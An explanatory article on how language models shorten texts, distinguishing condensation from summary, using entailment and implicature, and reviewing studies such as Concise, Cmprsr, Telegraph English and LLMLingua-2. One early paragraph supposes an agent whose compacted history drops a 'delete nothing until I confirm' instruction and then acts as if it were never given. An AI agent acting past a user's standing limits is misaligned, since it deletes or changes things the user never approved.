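# Shortening a text without changing its meaning: how language models condense, summarise and distort documents

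## What it means to shorten a text without changing its meaning

Someone who asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to shorten a document may want a summary or a condensation. A *summary* keeps what its writer judges most important and leaves out the rest, which suits a manager with ten minutes to read a ninety-page report. A *condensation* is a shorter text that says everything the source says and nothing more, so it could replace the source. This suits a writer who wants to cut only the padding from a draft. *Shortening* means any reduction in a text's length, whatever happens to its content.

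Condensing and summarising can both go wrong by changing what the text says. *Drift* is a difference in meaning between a source and its rewritten version that nobody asked for. It is an *omission* if the new version leaves out something the source says, and *unsupported content* if the new version says something the source does not say or imply. Anyone who asks for a summary is asking for most of the text to be left out, so a missing detail that would be drift in a condensation is usually acceptable in a summary.

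Many changes in meaning come from cutting *qualifiers*, which are words or phrases that limit a claim, such as "in adults", "on average", "may" or "except". Sentences are usually grammatical without them, so they are easy to cut, but the claim that remains is often broader or stronger.

Some shortened texts have no human reader. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, builds up a long working history. *Compaction* replaces that history with a shorter version so that the agent can continue. Suppose the user said at the start, "delete nothing until I confirm". That is a *side constraint*, a standing instruction about how the agent may do the task. If the shorter version omits it, the agent may continue as if the user had never given it.

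### The replacement test

*Conciseness* (Stahlberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines condensing a single sentence as making it less wordy "without changing its meaning, intent or sentiment", so that the result "can replace the original sentence within continuous text". A simple test is whether someone who reads only the paragraph with the shorter sentence learns the same things as someone who reads the original.

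The paper uses a news sentence about two oil companies to contrast shortening with summarising. The sentence cites a person involved in the talks, who said on Wednesday that Exxon and Mobil "have held discussions about" combining their business operations. One of the paper's models changed only "have held discussions about" to "have discussed", which cut the sentence from 21 words to 19. The nine-word summary in the data set keeps the talks, drops the unnamed insider and the day, and adds the phrase "possible merger". It would work as a headline, but it could not replace the sentence because it presents one insider's account as fact.

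The *length ratio* is the number of words in the shortened text divided by the number in the source. It is 0.90 for the model's version and 0.43 for the summary. Whoever requests a summary can set its length in advance, as newspapers do with headlines. The length of a condensation instead depends on how much padding the source contains, so a source with no padding can't be condensed.

English teachers also teach students to shorten sentences while keeping their meaning. In *Revision for Concision*, Mu and Lim (2022) collected 536 before-and-after sentence pairs from college and university writing centres. Typical edits replace "due to the fact that" with "because" and "has the ability to" with "can". On average, the sentences shrink from 15.3 words to 9.9, a ratio of 0.64, but these are teaching examples, and ordinary prose can probably be cut less.

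Mu and Lim define the task as producing a paraphrase in which a reader can find as little wordiness as possible. They also propose a score that puts the goals in order of priority:

χ = α²(γ − 1) + α(ρ − 1) + (1 − ω)

Here γ stands for correct grammar, ρ for completeness of information and ω for the wordiness that remains, each on a scale from 0 to 1, while α is some large number. If grammar and completeness are perfect, the first two terms vanish and the score is simply the reduction in wordiness. Now suppose that α is 20 and the revision keeps only 90% of the information. The middle term becomes −2. The last term can never exceed 1, so no amount of brevity makes up for the loss. (This does depend on α: to punish a loss of 1% in the same way, it would have to be above 100.)

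Even teachers' examples of concision sometimes change the meaning. Mu and Lim quote one that starts from a plan to "conduct a study of ants and the setup of their colonies". Its most concise version, "this report studies ants", leaves out the colonies, so it is a summary.

### One-way and two-way entailment

Entailment makes the replacement test more exact. One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. A condensation and its source entail each other. A source also entails an accurate summary of it, but the summary does not entail the source.

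Researchers who build software to detect entailment use a looser notion of it. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) counts one text as entailing another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. It also gives a version in logic, which can be applied to shortening. Let S be the content of the source, C the content of the shorter text, and B the background knowledge that all speakers of the language share. ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "entails".

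S ∧ B ⊨ C (the shorter text adds nothing)

C ∧ B ⊨ S (the shorter text loses nothing)

A condensation must add nothing that the original doesn't support and omit none of the original's meaning. An accurate summary has to meet only the first condition, so it can leave things out.

Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis use "paraphrase" to mean two-way entailment. Their example of one-way entailment comes from a collection of compressed news sentences. In the source, a man says that Mother Catherine, an 82-year-old mother superior, will attend a hearing on Friday. A human editor cut this to the statement that Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend. Anyone who accepts the long version will accept the short one, which omits what she will attend and when. Strictly speaking, even the entailment from long to short is doubtful here, because the long sentence ends with "he said" and the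 man could be mistaken. The cut still counts as entailment under the looser definition, which assumes a reader who trusts the text.

Whether one sentence entails another can depend on the background knowledge B. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "the Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" only if B contains the rule that whatever someone paints is that person's work. B does not support the reverse inference, since a person's work may also be a symphony. Entailment can also depend on which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. An explosion near a bank is an explosion near a building if "bank" means a financial institution, but not if it means the side of a river.

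Checking every statement in a long document this way takes a lot of work, so researchers often use substitutes. A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's output, for instance on whether it agrees with a source. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects have similar lists. A *round trip* is a transformation followed by its reverse, such as shortening a text and then expanding it again. Researchers count any difference from the original as damage.

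### One sentence, three shorter versions

Consider this sentence of 54 words, from an imaginary report on a medical trial:

> It should be noted that, in the trial, which enrolled a total of 212 adults who had mild asthma, those participants who were given the inhaler reported, on average, a smaller number of night-time attacks than those who were given a placebo, although this difference was no longer present after six months had passed.

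A condensation needs 32 words:

> In the trial of 212 adults with mild asthma, those given the inhaler reported fewer night-time attacks on average than those given a placebo, but the difference was gone after six months.

The shorter version drops the opening formula, reduces "which enrolled a total of" to "of", and replaces "a smaller number of" with "fewer". It keeps all the qualifiers: the patients are adults, their asthma is mild, the result is an average of what they reported, and it did not last. A reader could recover every factual claim in the source from this version.

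A summary can be half the length of the condensation, at 16 words:

> In the trial, the inhaler group at first reported fewer night-time attacks than the placebo group.

The summary omits the number of patients, their age group and the severity of their asthma. It also omits "on average". A strict reader might object that if the groups differed in size, a lower average need not mean a lower total, but most readers will take the comparison as the source meant it. The summary replaces the six months with "at first". Without those two words, the sentence would still be literally true, since the inhaler group did report fewer attacks for a while, but a reader would naturally suppose that the benefit lasted. One-way entailment does not catch statements that are true but misleading in this way.

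Then there is a version that has drifted:

> The inhaler prevents night-time asthma attacks.

Only one of the short version's six words, "prevents", is absent from the source. The other distortions come from cutting. The source reports "fewer" attacks, but the most natural reading of the short version is that there are none. The short version also presents what patients reported as what happened. Because it omits the trial, the patient group and the time limit, its claim covers anyone with asthma for as long as they use the inhaler, although according to the source the advantage over the placebo had gone after six months. The omissions have therefore produced unsupported content, and a reader who sees only the short version cannot tell.

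A text's length alone does not show which kind it is. Replacing "reported" with "had" in the condensation leaves it at 32 words, but it then states as fact what the source presents as the patients' own account.

| Version | Words | Length ratio | Does the source entail it? | Does it entail the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 32 | 0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| Condensation with "had" for "reported" | 32 | 0.59 | No | No |
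| Summary | 16 | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| Drifted version | 6 | 0.11 | No | No |

### What a summary has to choose

"A trial took place" also follows from the inhaler sentence, but it is useless as a summary. A summary has to pick the right things as well as be true to its source. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined summarising as reducing a text by "selection and/or generalisation on what is important in the source", and spent much of the paper on how hard "important" is to define. What is important depends on who will read the summary, in what situation and for what use, and she regarded the all-purpose summary as an illusion. Her worked example is a service that sends summaries of book reviews to public librarians. To decide whether to buy a book, they need to know which aspects of it the reviewer discussed and what the reviewer thought of it.

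Two accurate summaries of one report may therefore have little in common if one is for an accountant and the other for an engineer, whereas two condensations of it should agree on everything. Sparck Jones also allowed a summary to include information from outside the source, for instance to help readers who know less than the original audience. Such an addition is not drift if it is part of the assignment.

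Summarising programs are either extractive, copying sentences from the source, or abstractive, writing new ones. Copying adds no new wording, but it can leave a "they" or a "this result" in the summary without the sentence that explains it, and Sparck Jones judged the output of extractive systems not very coherent. An abstractive summariser can connect its sentences properly and generalise over several from the source, but because it chooses its own words, it can also make claims that aren't in the source.

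Paraphrase and simplification are closely related to shortening, but they need not make a text shorter. A paraphrase says the same thing in other words, at any length. Simplification makes a text easier to read, sometimes by adding words. For example, Stahlberg and colleagues mention replacing "to portray" with "to describe very vividly". Someone condensing the text would willingly do the opposite and choose a rarer word because it is shorter.

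### Why exact sameness is an ideal

Two texts that entail each other agree on the facts, but they can still differ in what they suggest. The best-known example comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), in which a reviewer writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of "Home sweet home". Readers wonder why the reviewer avoided the obvious word "sang", and they conclude that the performance was dreadful. Grice called a meaning conveyed indirectly in this way an implicature. The reviewer's phrase is a natural candidate for shortening because it is nearly synonymous with "sang", but replacing it would remove the verdict on the performance.

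Grice's theory also explains why the summary of the inhaler trial needed "at first". Readers assume that a cooperative writer gives as much information as the purpose requires. They expect the writer to say so if the benefit faded, and they take silence as a sign that it lasted.

Grammar carries implications as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* compares "Ravel was a Spaniard and wrote Spanish-style music" with "Ravel, a Spaniard, wrote Spanish-style music". The second is two words shorter and has the same entailments. Ravel was French, so the longer sentence is plainly false, but it is less clear that "false" is the right word for the shorter one, which presents the error as something the reader already accepts. Turning a full clause into a phrase between commas is a standard way to tighten prose, and it can move a disputed claim into the background. Similarly,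 cutting "therefore" from a description of the queen as "English and therefore brave" removes the implication that her bravery follows from her Englishness.

On this view, even the 32-word condensation is not quite perfect, because it leaves out "It should be noted that". If a report uses that phrase only once, it marks the result as more important than those around it. Most editors would call the phrase padding, and they would be right if the report used it in every paragraph.

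Stahlberg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their definition. Brevity can itself carry a message, as when a short order signals an emergency, and Lincoln's Gettysburg Address owes some of its force to being short. They also note that both their systems and their human annotators sometimes dropped a little information to shorten a sentence. They think this might be acceptable in practice, although it contradicts their definition.

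Information is redundant only for readers who already have it or can get it elsewhere. A sentence about the American Civil War can shorten "the Northern States" to "the North" only for readers who know which war it is about and who fought in it. Readers can also get information from the surrounding text. If the sentence before the inhaler result introduces a trial of 212 adults with mild asthma, the condensed version can begin with "Those given the inhaler" and shrink to 23 words, a ratio of 0.43, without losing anything. If a later sentence refers to "the 212 patients mentioned above", the same cut breaks that reference.

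Stahlberg and colleagues deliberately left context out of their definition, and their annotators worked on each sentence in isolation. This makes the task easier to set and to mark. But a shortened sentence can pass on its own and still fail the replacement test once it is back in its paragraph. In other cases, an editor who could see the whole document could safely have cut more. What counts as "everything the source says" always depends on who is reading and where the sentence appears.

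### Wierda's argument that ChatGPT only shortens

Gerben Wierda, who writes about IT strategy and architecture, used a similar distinction in *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind* (2024). He claimed that ChatGPT "doesn't summarise" and that, when asked for a summary, "it instead shortens the text". He later reworded the statement in the first person, as a report of his own experience. In one of his examples, ChatGPT's summary of a paper on pensions left out the main proposal, which took up about a quarter of the paper.

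Wierda used "shortens" to mean making a text smaller without grasping what it is for. The pensions summary fits that description. It left out too much to be a condensation, and it was a poor summary. A blogger who shared Wierda's post compared such output to an easy-reader edition with occasional errors, and warned newsrooms that AI-written takeaways could miss an article's most pertinent points.

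The example does show that selection requires judging what is important, and that fluent, accurate sentences are no sign that the judgement was sound, since a summary made of them can still miss the main point. ChatGPT left out the proposal even though the paper emphasised it strongly, giving it a quarter of its length. This counts against Sparck Jones's hope for simple summarising programs. She argued that writers emphasise and repeat what matters to them, so even a program with a shallow grasp of the text should pick up most of it.

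The general claim is much less convincing than the example. Anything that cuts a long paper to a few paragraphs has selected what to keep, and one bad selection cannot show that ChatGPT didn't rank the parts by importance, since it may have ranked them wrongly. The request may also have contributed to the error. "Summarise this" doesn't specify a reader or a purpose, though it is hard to think of a purpose for which the main proposal of a policy paper would not matter. The most important limitation is that Wierda tried only a few texts, on a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. His result is a good reason to check a summary against its source, but it is weak evidence of how often current models fail in this way.

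Finding that out would take many documents, each summarised at more than one length. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable design. It has a model summarise the same document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a well-behaved model will drop the least important information first. The results for each document go into a grid with a row for every topic and a column for every length, and each cell scores from 0 to 1 how far the summary covers that topic. If a model ranks topics consistently, those in its ten-word summary should also appear in all the longer ones. If it shortens the text without ranking topics, they should appear and disappear without much pattern. For the pensions paper, the row to check would be the one for the main proposal. A consistent ranking could still be a bad one, so somebody who knows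 about pensions would have to rank the topics too, for comparison.

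## Making sentences concise: Google's 2022 test and later models

Testing condensation requires good examples of it, and two groups published some within weeks of each other in late 2022. Mu and Lim took theirs from writing centres. Stahlberg and colleagues, at Google, had people shorten 2,000 ordinary Wikipedia sentences of at least 15 words in two ways.

For the first set, *Concise-Lite*, two annotators could rewrite or delete phrases of three to five words, but they had to keep the sentence's general order. For *Concise-Full*, five annotators could reorganise the whole sentence to make it as short as possible, provided it kept its meaning and lost no "critical information".

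### How much people cut

The source sentences average 23.7 words. The Concise-Lite versions average 21.2 words, 11% fewer, and the Concise-Full versions average 20.1, 15% fewer. The writing centres' teaching examples shrank by 36%.

It is tempting to read 15% as the most that anyone can cut from ordinary prose without losing anything. The instructions don't support that. The Concise-Lite annotators could not restructure a sentence at all, and the Concise-Full annotators saw each sentence without its context. Another of the paper's data sets suggests there is more slack. It comes from translation tests in which four people had each translated the same Arabic or Chinese sentence into English. The longest translations average 31.9 words and the shortest 26.1, which is 18% less, although the translators' job was to translate and not to be brief. (Picking the longest and shortest of four exaggerates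 the gap, and some of the short ones may have left something out.)

The annotators also lost information, so the 15% figure is too high in another way. In one source sentence, "approximately 50%" of viewers watch one to three hours of television a day, but in a Concise-Full version the figure is 50%. In another, the Keetoowahs, a Cherokee group, sided with the North in the American Civil War "almost without exception". The paper prints one human version from each set, and both omit this qualification. A sentence about "Helplessly Hoping", a 1969 song by the American folk rock group Crosby, Stills, and Nash, was rewritten to say that the group's "Helplessly Hoping" was released in 1969. These cuts fail the replacement test, although most seem harmless and the annotators were allowed to drop information that wasn't critical.

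The figures show how much careful people cut from edited prose when they worked one sentence at a time and accepted a few losses of meaning. Anyone who wants such prose cut to half its length probably wants a summary.

### Scoring a system by its edits

To score a computer's attempts, Stahlberg and colleagues borrowed a method from grammar correction. A program lines up the source with the shortened sentence and lists the edits, each consisting of a span of words in the source and whatever replaces it. Changing "per day" to "daily" is one edit. The program then checks the system's edits against the annotators'. Precision (P) is the percentage of the system's edits that match, and recall (R) is the percentage of the annotators' edits that the system found. The two combine into a single score:

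F0.5 = (1 + 0.5²) × P × R / (0.5² × P + R)

The 0.5 gives precision twice the weight of recall. The reasoning is that a writing assistant does more harm with a bad change than with a missed opportunity. The best system on Concise-Lite had a precision of 18.4 and a recall of 19.5:

F0.5 = 1.25 × 18.4 × 19.5 / (0.25 × 18.4 + 19.5) = 448.5 / 24.1 = 18.6

Fewer than one in five of its edits matched an annotator's, and this was the winner.

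| System | Concise-Lite | Concise-Full |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus (summarising) | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Long-T5 (summarising) | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| LaMDA (general model, given an instruction) | 5.1 | 9.6 |
| T5 trained to simplify | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| Paraphrasing system | 10.4 | 16.7 |
| T5 trained to be concise | 18.6 | 28.0 |

The summarising systems come last by a wide margin. The comparison is partly unfair, since they were trained on whole documents and a single sentence is unusual input. Still, their output shows how different summarising is from making a sentence concise. Given a sentence about a man who studied at four universities and earned a medical degree in 1910, Long-T5 produced "German Doctor Emil Henckel von Donnersmarck Dies at 87". Nothing in the original sentence supports the name, the death or the age.

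Only LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, was used the way people use such models today. It received the sentence and the request "Rewrite it to be more concise." It did far worse than T5, despite having 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to T5's 11 billion. It sometimes added information, such as the claim that "Helplessly Hoping" was written for Stephen Stills's wife. Showing it a few worked examples did not help in preliminary trials, though the researchers expected that a more systematic search for prompts would.

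T5 led because of its training data. Stahlberg and colleagues translated English news sentences into French, German, Japanese or Russian and back, then trained the model to turn the longer sentence of each pair into the shorter. This easily produces millions of examples, but a sentence often comes back with a synonym that is no shorter, such as "nearly" for "almost", and the model learns to make these needless swaps too. Most of the trained systems made such a swap in about one sentence in ten.

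### Disagreement among the annotators

A good edit can get a low score. If the annotators all wrote "daily", a system that wrote "a day" gets no credit. Stahlberg and colleagues scored each of the five Concise-Full annotators against the other four, and the results were 18.1, 24.5, 32.0, 46.9 and 50.9. A version of T5 scored 22.0 against the same four people as the annotator who scored 18.1, but the researchers rightly refuse to call this human-level performance. The annotators' scores show that people seldom choose the same concise wording, so a system's score is a poor measure of how good its sentences are. The ranking of the systems is more informative, since they were all scored against the same references.

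*ConCISE* (2025) scores answers without references. It calls an answer concise if no word can be removed without harming its meaning or accuracy. A language model makes three shorter versions of the answer, two of them summaries and one with only the non-essential words removed, and the score averages their length ratios. An answer that barely shrinks counts as concise. But any long text has a short summary, whether or not it is padded, so two of the three ratios partly measure something other than concision.

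Edit scores also don't measure how serious a mistake is, so Stahlberg and colleagues used a similarity score, which has its own weaknesses, to compare each output's meaning with its source. They found a trade-off between shortening sentences and preserving their meaning. Extra training on the longest and shortest translations made the systems' sentences shorter but less similar to the source. T5's sentences were closer to the source than a smaller model's, and slightly longer. LaMDA changed the meaning more than the others and shortened the text only a little.

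Mu and Lim found the same tension when they asked people to rate their systems. One system kept 99% of the information, but 47% of its output was still wordy. Another kept only 82%, with 41% still wordy. Their automatic measures scored the second slightly higher, 0.59 to 0.58. Their own formula, which puts completeness before brevity, scores the first much higher, 0.33 to −3.01, with perfect grammar and α set to 20. The ratings cover only about 14 sentences, but the gap in retained information is large.

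### Newer models and requested lengths

These systems are all outdated now. Current chat models follow instructions far better than LaMDA did, but there seem to be few direct tests of whether they can shorten a passage without losing any of its meaning. Most of the recent work instead shortens a text so that a second, more expensive model has less to process, and judges the result by how well that model answers questions about the text.

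In *Cmprsr*, the closest thing to a direct test, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models sections of meeting transcripts and asked them to preserve the content in 10%, 30% or 50% of the length. They gave the target length as a number of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). Of the 18 models in their main results, 14 kept about a third of the length or less when asked for half.

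| Model | Kept when asked for 10% | Asked for 30% | Asked for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 28% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 25% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 11% | 11% |

Most of the models seem to have a default length and stay close to it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote almost the same amount whether asked for 30% or 50%. For someone who wants a condensation, a text that is shorter than requested is worse than one that is longer, because the model has cut content it had room to keep.

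In the question-answering test, a model that read GPT-4.1 mini's versions answered 20% of the questions correctly at the shortest setting, 29% at the middle one and 30% at the longest. The small gain between the last two settings is unsurprising, because the text grew only from 30% to 33% of the original. Longer versions did not always lead to more correct answers, however. GPT-5 kept 56% of the transcript at the longest setting, but the model that read its version answered only 25% of the questions correctly. With LLMLingua-2, a program that only deletes words, 47% of the transcript remained and 42% of the answers were correct, more than with any of the rewriting models. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact figures are out of date.

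Zakazov and colleagues tuned their prompts with a program that repeatedly rewrites the instructions in response to failures. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best prompt raised the average score from a model judge by 0.51 on a ten-point scale, and outputs were only slightly further from the target length. That prompt stressed names of people and things and included examples of good and bad compressions. For GPT-4.1 mini, which started from a higher score, the gain was only 0.06. Instructions to estimate the token count and keep trimming brought its outputs slightly closer to the target length but lowered the judge's score by 0.25. The improved prompts helped only the model they were tuned for.

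Models also control length poorly in tasks other than shortening. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models to write answers, summaries, arguments and stories of exact lengths between 16 and 8,192 words. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, missed by 13% on average, and most of the others missed by 19% to 36%. Scores fell furthest on summarising, where the sources ran to 10,000 words or more. The researchers attribute much of the problem to the models miscounting the words they had written. The models did much better when given a maximum length, and 19 of them scored above 90 out of 100. A maximum is easy to obey because a text that is far too short also satisfies it, so asking for a condensation of "at most 500 words" doesn't prevent overcutting.

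Checking the length and trying again works much better. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) has models compress the working histories of AI agents to 10% of their length, measures each attempt and asks again if it misses, up to a fixed number of calls. Of 2,400 final versions, 86.7% were between 9.7% and 10.3% of the original length. The share was about 60% for the group of tasks with the longest histories. *GACC-Bench* (2026) instead cuts off the end of any text that exceeds its length budget. It also tells the model what the reader wants to know, so it tests summarising for a purpose. Both methods control only the length, so a text of the right size can still leave out important information.

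### Telling a model to drop nothing

A model given a set length has to drop content when the source has too little padding. In *Telegraph English*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead let the length vary and told o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to drop only what a reader could infer from the remaining text. The output is a shorthand in capital letters rather than prose, with one fact per line and about 40 symbols for relations such as "causes" or "therefore".

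Across 4,081 passages of up to 1,000 words, the shorthand used 41.5% fewer tokens on average, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as "roughly 50%". The savings varied widely, as they should when condensing text. The middle half of the passages kept between 41% and 74% of their tokens, and a few short, dense ones grew longer.

The shorthand preserved most of the main facts. GPT-4.1 answered every multiple-choice question about them correctly from the original passages and 99.1% from the shorthand. On a harder set of 801 questions about exact figures, conditions and secondary details, GPT-4o scored 99.6% with the originals and 96.5% with the shorthand, while the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 93.8% to 84.3%. The errors clustered in dates, units, conditions and numerical relationships. In one legal document, a deadline of "30 calendar days" became "30D", which could mean calendar or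 business days. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute this to the symbols rather than the model.

The paper's showcase example has a similar fault. In the source sentence, machine learning reduced false positives in medical diagnosis by "approximately 12%" compared with traditional methods. The shorthand omits the comparison and the word "approximately", even though the notation has a symbol for it. The annotator who shortened the sentence about television viewers also cut "approximately".

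### What "be concise" does to an answer

People often ask for brevity before there is any text to shorten. In *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) added the instruction "Be concise" to questions for three small open models, and the answers became 36% to 50% shorter. These were different answers that covered less, not condensed versions of the longer ones, though a shorter answer may well serve the user better.

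The models had little repetition to remove, since only 2% to 6% of the sentences in their ordinary answers restated an earlier point. A model did no better than chance when asked to pick out the redundant sentences in its own answer.

Alyosify and colleagues then tried to remove the repetition with a separate program, which hid a sentence if the sentences already shown entailed it. The researchers read 936 of the deletions and judged that 59% of them harmed the answer. Their automatic measures had missed this damage. In a list of baby names, for example, several entries included the sentence "It is a unisex name." The program treated the later ones as repeats of the first, although each was about a different name. It also hid the answer to another question, "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na", because it treated the sentence as a restatement of the question.

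Requiring stronger evidence of entailment did not help, since two identical sentences entail each other perfectly. Comparing a sentence in a list only with others in the same entry did help, along with a few further restrictions. With these changes, the share of harmful deletions on new questions fell to about 10%, but the program removed only around 1% of the text. Deleting repeated sentences therefore cannot make an answer much shorter, at least for these models. Most of the shortening has to come from tighter wording within sentences.

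### Rewriting maths solutions

Mathematical solutions are easier to check than most prose because each problem has one right answer. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models solve 90 problems from a competition for American school students and then rewrite each solution. The prompt asked for a version "as succinctly as possible while preserving enough information to infer the correct answer". This is less strict than condensation, since a rewrite may drop any step that is not needed to infer the answer.

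Claude Haiku, the smallest model in the family, typically shortened a solution from about 2,100 characters to about 590, or 28% of its length. Much of the deleted text was stock phrasing, such as "Step 1" and "Therefore". The researchers wanted to save storage, so they also compressed both versions with a method that uses less space for text that a language model can easily predict. The long solutions shrank to about 5.3% of their size, while the short ones, with the predictable phrases gone, shrank only to about 9.5%.

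The paper puts the resulting saving at roughly 40%, but its other figures imply more:

2,100 × 0.053 ≈ 111

590 × 0.095 ≈ 56

The second number is almost exactly half the first, so the saving is about 50%. Elsewhere the paper describes the gain as roughly a factor of two. The percentages may be relative to tokens rather than characters. If the terse versions contain more tokens per character, the true saving would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

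Shortening the solutions doesn't seem to have made them less accurate, at least for Claude Opus, the largest model. Its full solutions gave the right answer about 70% of the time, and its succinct rewrites 70% to 71%. For Haiku, which supplied the character counts, the paper shows accuracy only in a chart. To prevent a rewrite from simply stating the answer and dropping the reasoning, Rinberg and colleagues replaced the final answer with question marks before the rewriting. The model then had to work out the answer again from its own short version.

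They concede this check is imperfect. A short version can reveal the answer through a numerical pattern without preserving the argument, and a person might find it much harder to follow than a model does. A capable model may also fill in missing steps or solve the problem from scratch. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the rewrite kept enough for that model to reach the answer, but much weaker evidence that it kept the whole solution.

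## Shortening by deletion alone: LLMLingua-2

Models that choose their own words can add claims to a text, as LaMDA did when it shortened the sentence about "Helplessly Hoping". *LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that can only delete words, and says that its design "guarantees faithfulness". The design does guarantee that every remaining word comes from the source, but a deletion can still produce a new claim, most obviously when the deleted word is "not".

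### Early work on deleting words

Researchers call this kind of shortening *sentence compression*, and it goes back at least to Kevin Knight and Daniel Marcu in 2000. In 2013 Katja Filippova and Yasemin Altun produced a large set of examples automatically, using news headlines to decide which words of an article's first sentence to keep. *Human acceptability judgements for extractive sentence compression* (Handler, Dillon and O'Connor, 2019) reprints one about Pakistan's ambassador to Afghanistan, who disappeared in a Taliban area. The short version is "Pakistan launched a search for its missing ambassador." This is a summary, since it omits where he served and where he disappeared.

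Another example in that data set shortens "mcdonalds is teaching their employees to say 'no' to fast food" to "mcdonalds is teaching to say to fast food". Niu, Xiong and Socher (2019) point out in *Deleter* that the result makes no sense. Their own program tries out deletions and uses BERT, an early language model, to pick those that leave the most natural-sounding sentence. They acknowledge that it readily turns "i do not love NLP" (natural language processing) into "i do love NLP", a mistake that is harder to spot because the result is good English. Given "i think america is still a fairly crowded country by the way", the program removes "still", "fairly", "by the way", "crowded" and "i think", in that order, leaving "america is a country".

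Handler and colleagues asked people whether a shortened sentence sounded good, and told them to answer yes if it did, even when the deletion had changed its meaning. They explain that they set meaning aside because detecting such changes is closely tied to recognising entailment, which was then an unsolved problem.

Desai, Xu and Durrett (2020) did check the facts in *Compressive Summarization with Plausibility and Salience Modeling*, which describes a system that summarises documents by picking sentences and deleting phrases from them. One source sentence is about the arsenic exposure of drinkers "of some California wine". It blames the negligence "of dozens of California wineries", "according to the class action complaint". The system's grammar rules list all three quoted phrases as candidates for deletion. Deleting the first would extend the claim to all drinkers, deleting the second would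 leave out who was negligent, and deleting the third would present an allegation as fact.

In 50 summaries of CNN articles, annotators judged that 75.7% of the deletions allowed by the rules were factually sound. Desai and colleagues then added a model, trained on Filippova and Altun's examples, that could block a deletion, which raised the figure to 89.7%.

### How LLMLingua-2 learns what to delete

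LLMLingua-2 shortens prompts, the texts that people give to language models, so that a large model has less to process. Pan and colleagues trained it to imitate deletions made by OpenAI's GPT-4.

LLMLingua-2 gave GPT-4 meeting transcripts and told it to shorten them only by removing unimportant words, without reordering, changing, abbreviating or adding any. The result was to be as short as possible while keeping as much information as possible, so that GPT-4 could later rebuild the original. The paper set no target length, because GPT-4 often missed such targets and because some passages contain more padding than others. GPT-4 removed far too much from long transcripts, so the paper split each one into pieces of at most 512 tokens. In its comparison, this raised the share of the text that was kept from about 5% to 38%.

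GPT-4 did not always follow its instructions. In one passage, a city manager recommends three resolutions: to join a programme called Victory Pace, to join another called California First, and to consent to the inclusion of "certain properties" in a third, California Hero. GPT-4's version still mentions three resolutions but lists only two, omitting Victory Pace. It also changes "consenting" to "consent", reverses the order of "inclusion" and "properties", and drops "certain". Only the changed word and the changed order break the rules about wording, because those rules allow deletions, even of a whole resolution.

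Next, a program aligns the two versions. For each word in GPT-4's text, it searches the source near the previous match, because a word such as "program" may occur several times. It accepts differences in tense or number, so "consent" can match "consenting". It labels the matched source words "keep" and the rest "drop".

After discarding the worst examples, Pan and colleagues used these labels to train a small model with 355 million parameters. It uses the words on both sides of each word to estimate the probability that the word belongs in the short version. If the user wants a third of the text, the program keeps the third of the words with the highest probabilities, in their original order. When GPT-4 made the deletions, it tended to keep nouns, adjectives and numerals, which don't include "not", "may", "only" or "unless".

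### Variation rate and alignment gap

To find the worst examples, Pan and colleagues use two measures. The *variation rate* (VR) is the share of words in the shortened text that do not occur in the source. The *alignment gap* (AG) shows whether the labelling program has missed words that it should have found. It is the difference between a hitting rate (HR) and a matching rate (MR):

VR = words in the short text that are absent from the source / words in the short text

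HR = words in the short text that occur in the source / words in the source

MR = source words labelled "keep" / words in the source

AG = HR − MR

They discard the 5% of examples with the highest variation rates and the 10% with the largest alignment gaps.

Suppose the source is a ten-word rule, "Members may not sell any unused parking permits to visitors", and GPT-4 shortens it to "Members may not sell permits to guests". One of these seven words, "guests", is new, so the variation rate is 1/7, or about 0.14. The other six occur in the source, so the hitting rate is 6/10. If the labelling program finds only five of them, the matching rate is 5/10 and the alignment gap is 0.1.

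Now suppose GPT-4 instead writes "Members may sell unused parking permits to visitors", and the program finds all eight words. The variation rate is 0, and the hitting and matching rates are both 8/10, so the alignment gap is also 0. Both scores are perfect, but the sentence permits what the rule forbids. The measures detect added words and faulty labels, as intended, but they cannot detect a harmful deletion.

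### Task scores and rebuilt transcripts

Pan and colleagues tested LLMLingua-2 mainly by giving its output to another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and scoring the answers. The last column of the table shows how well that model did with little more than the question.

| Test | Text kept | Score with full text | Score with shortened text | Score with almost no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank (questions about meetings) | 32% | 87.8 | 86.9 | not reported |
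| LongBench (long documents) | 33% | 44.0 | 42.4 | 23.5 |
| LongBench | 19% | 44.0 | 39.1 | 23.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19% | 78.9 | 79.1 | 48.8 |
| GSM8K | 8% | 78.9 | 77.8 | 48.8 |

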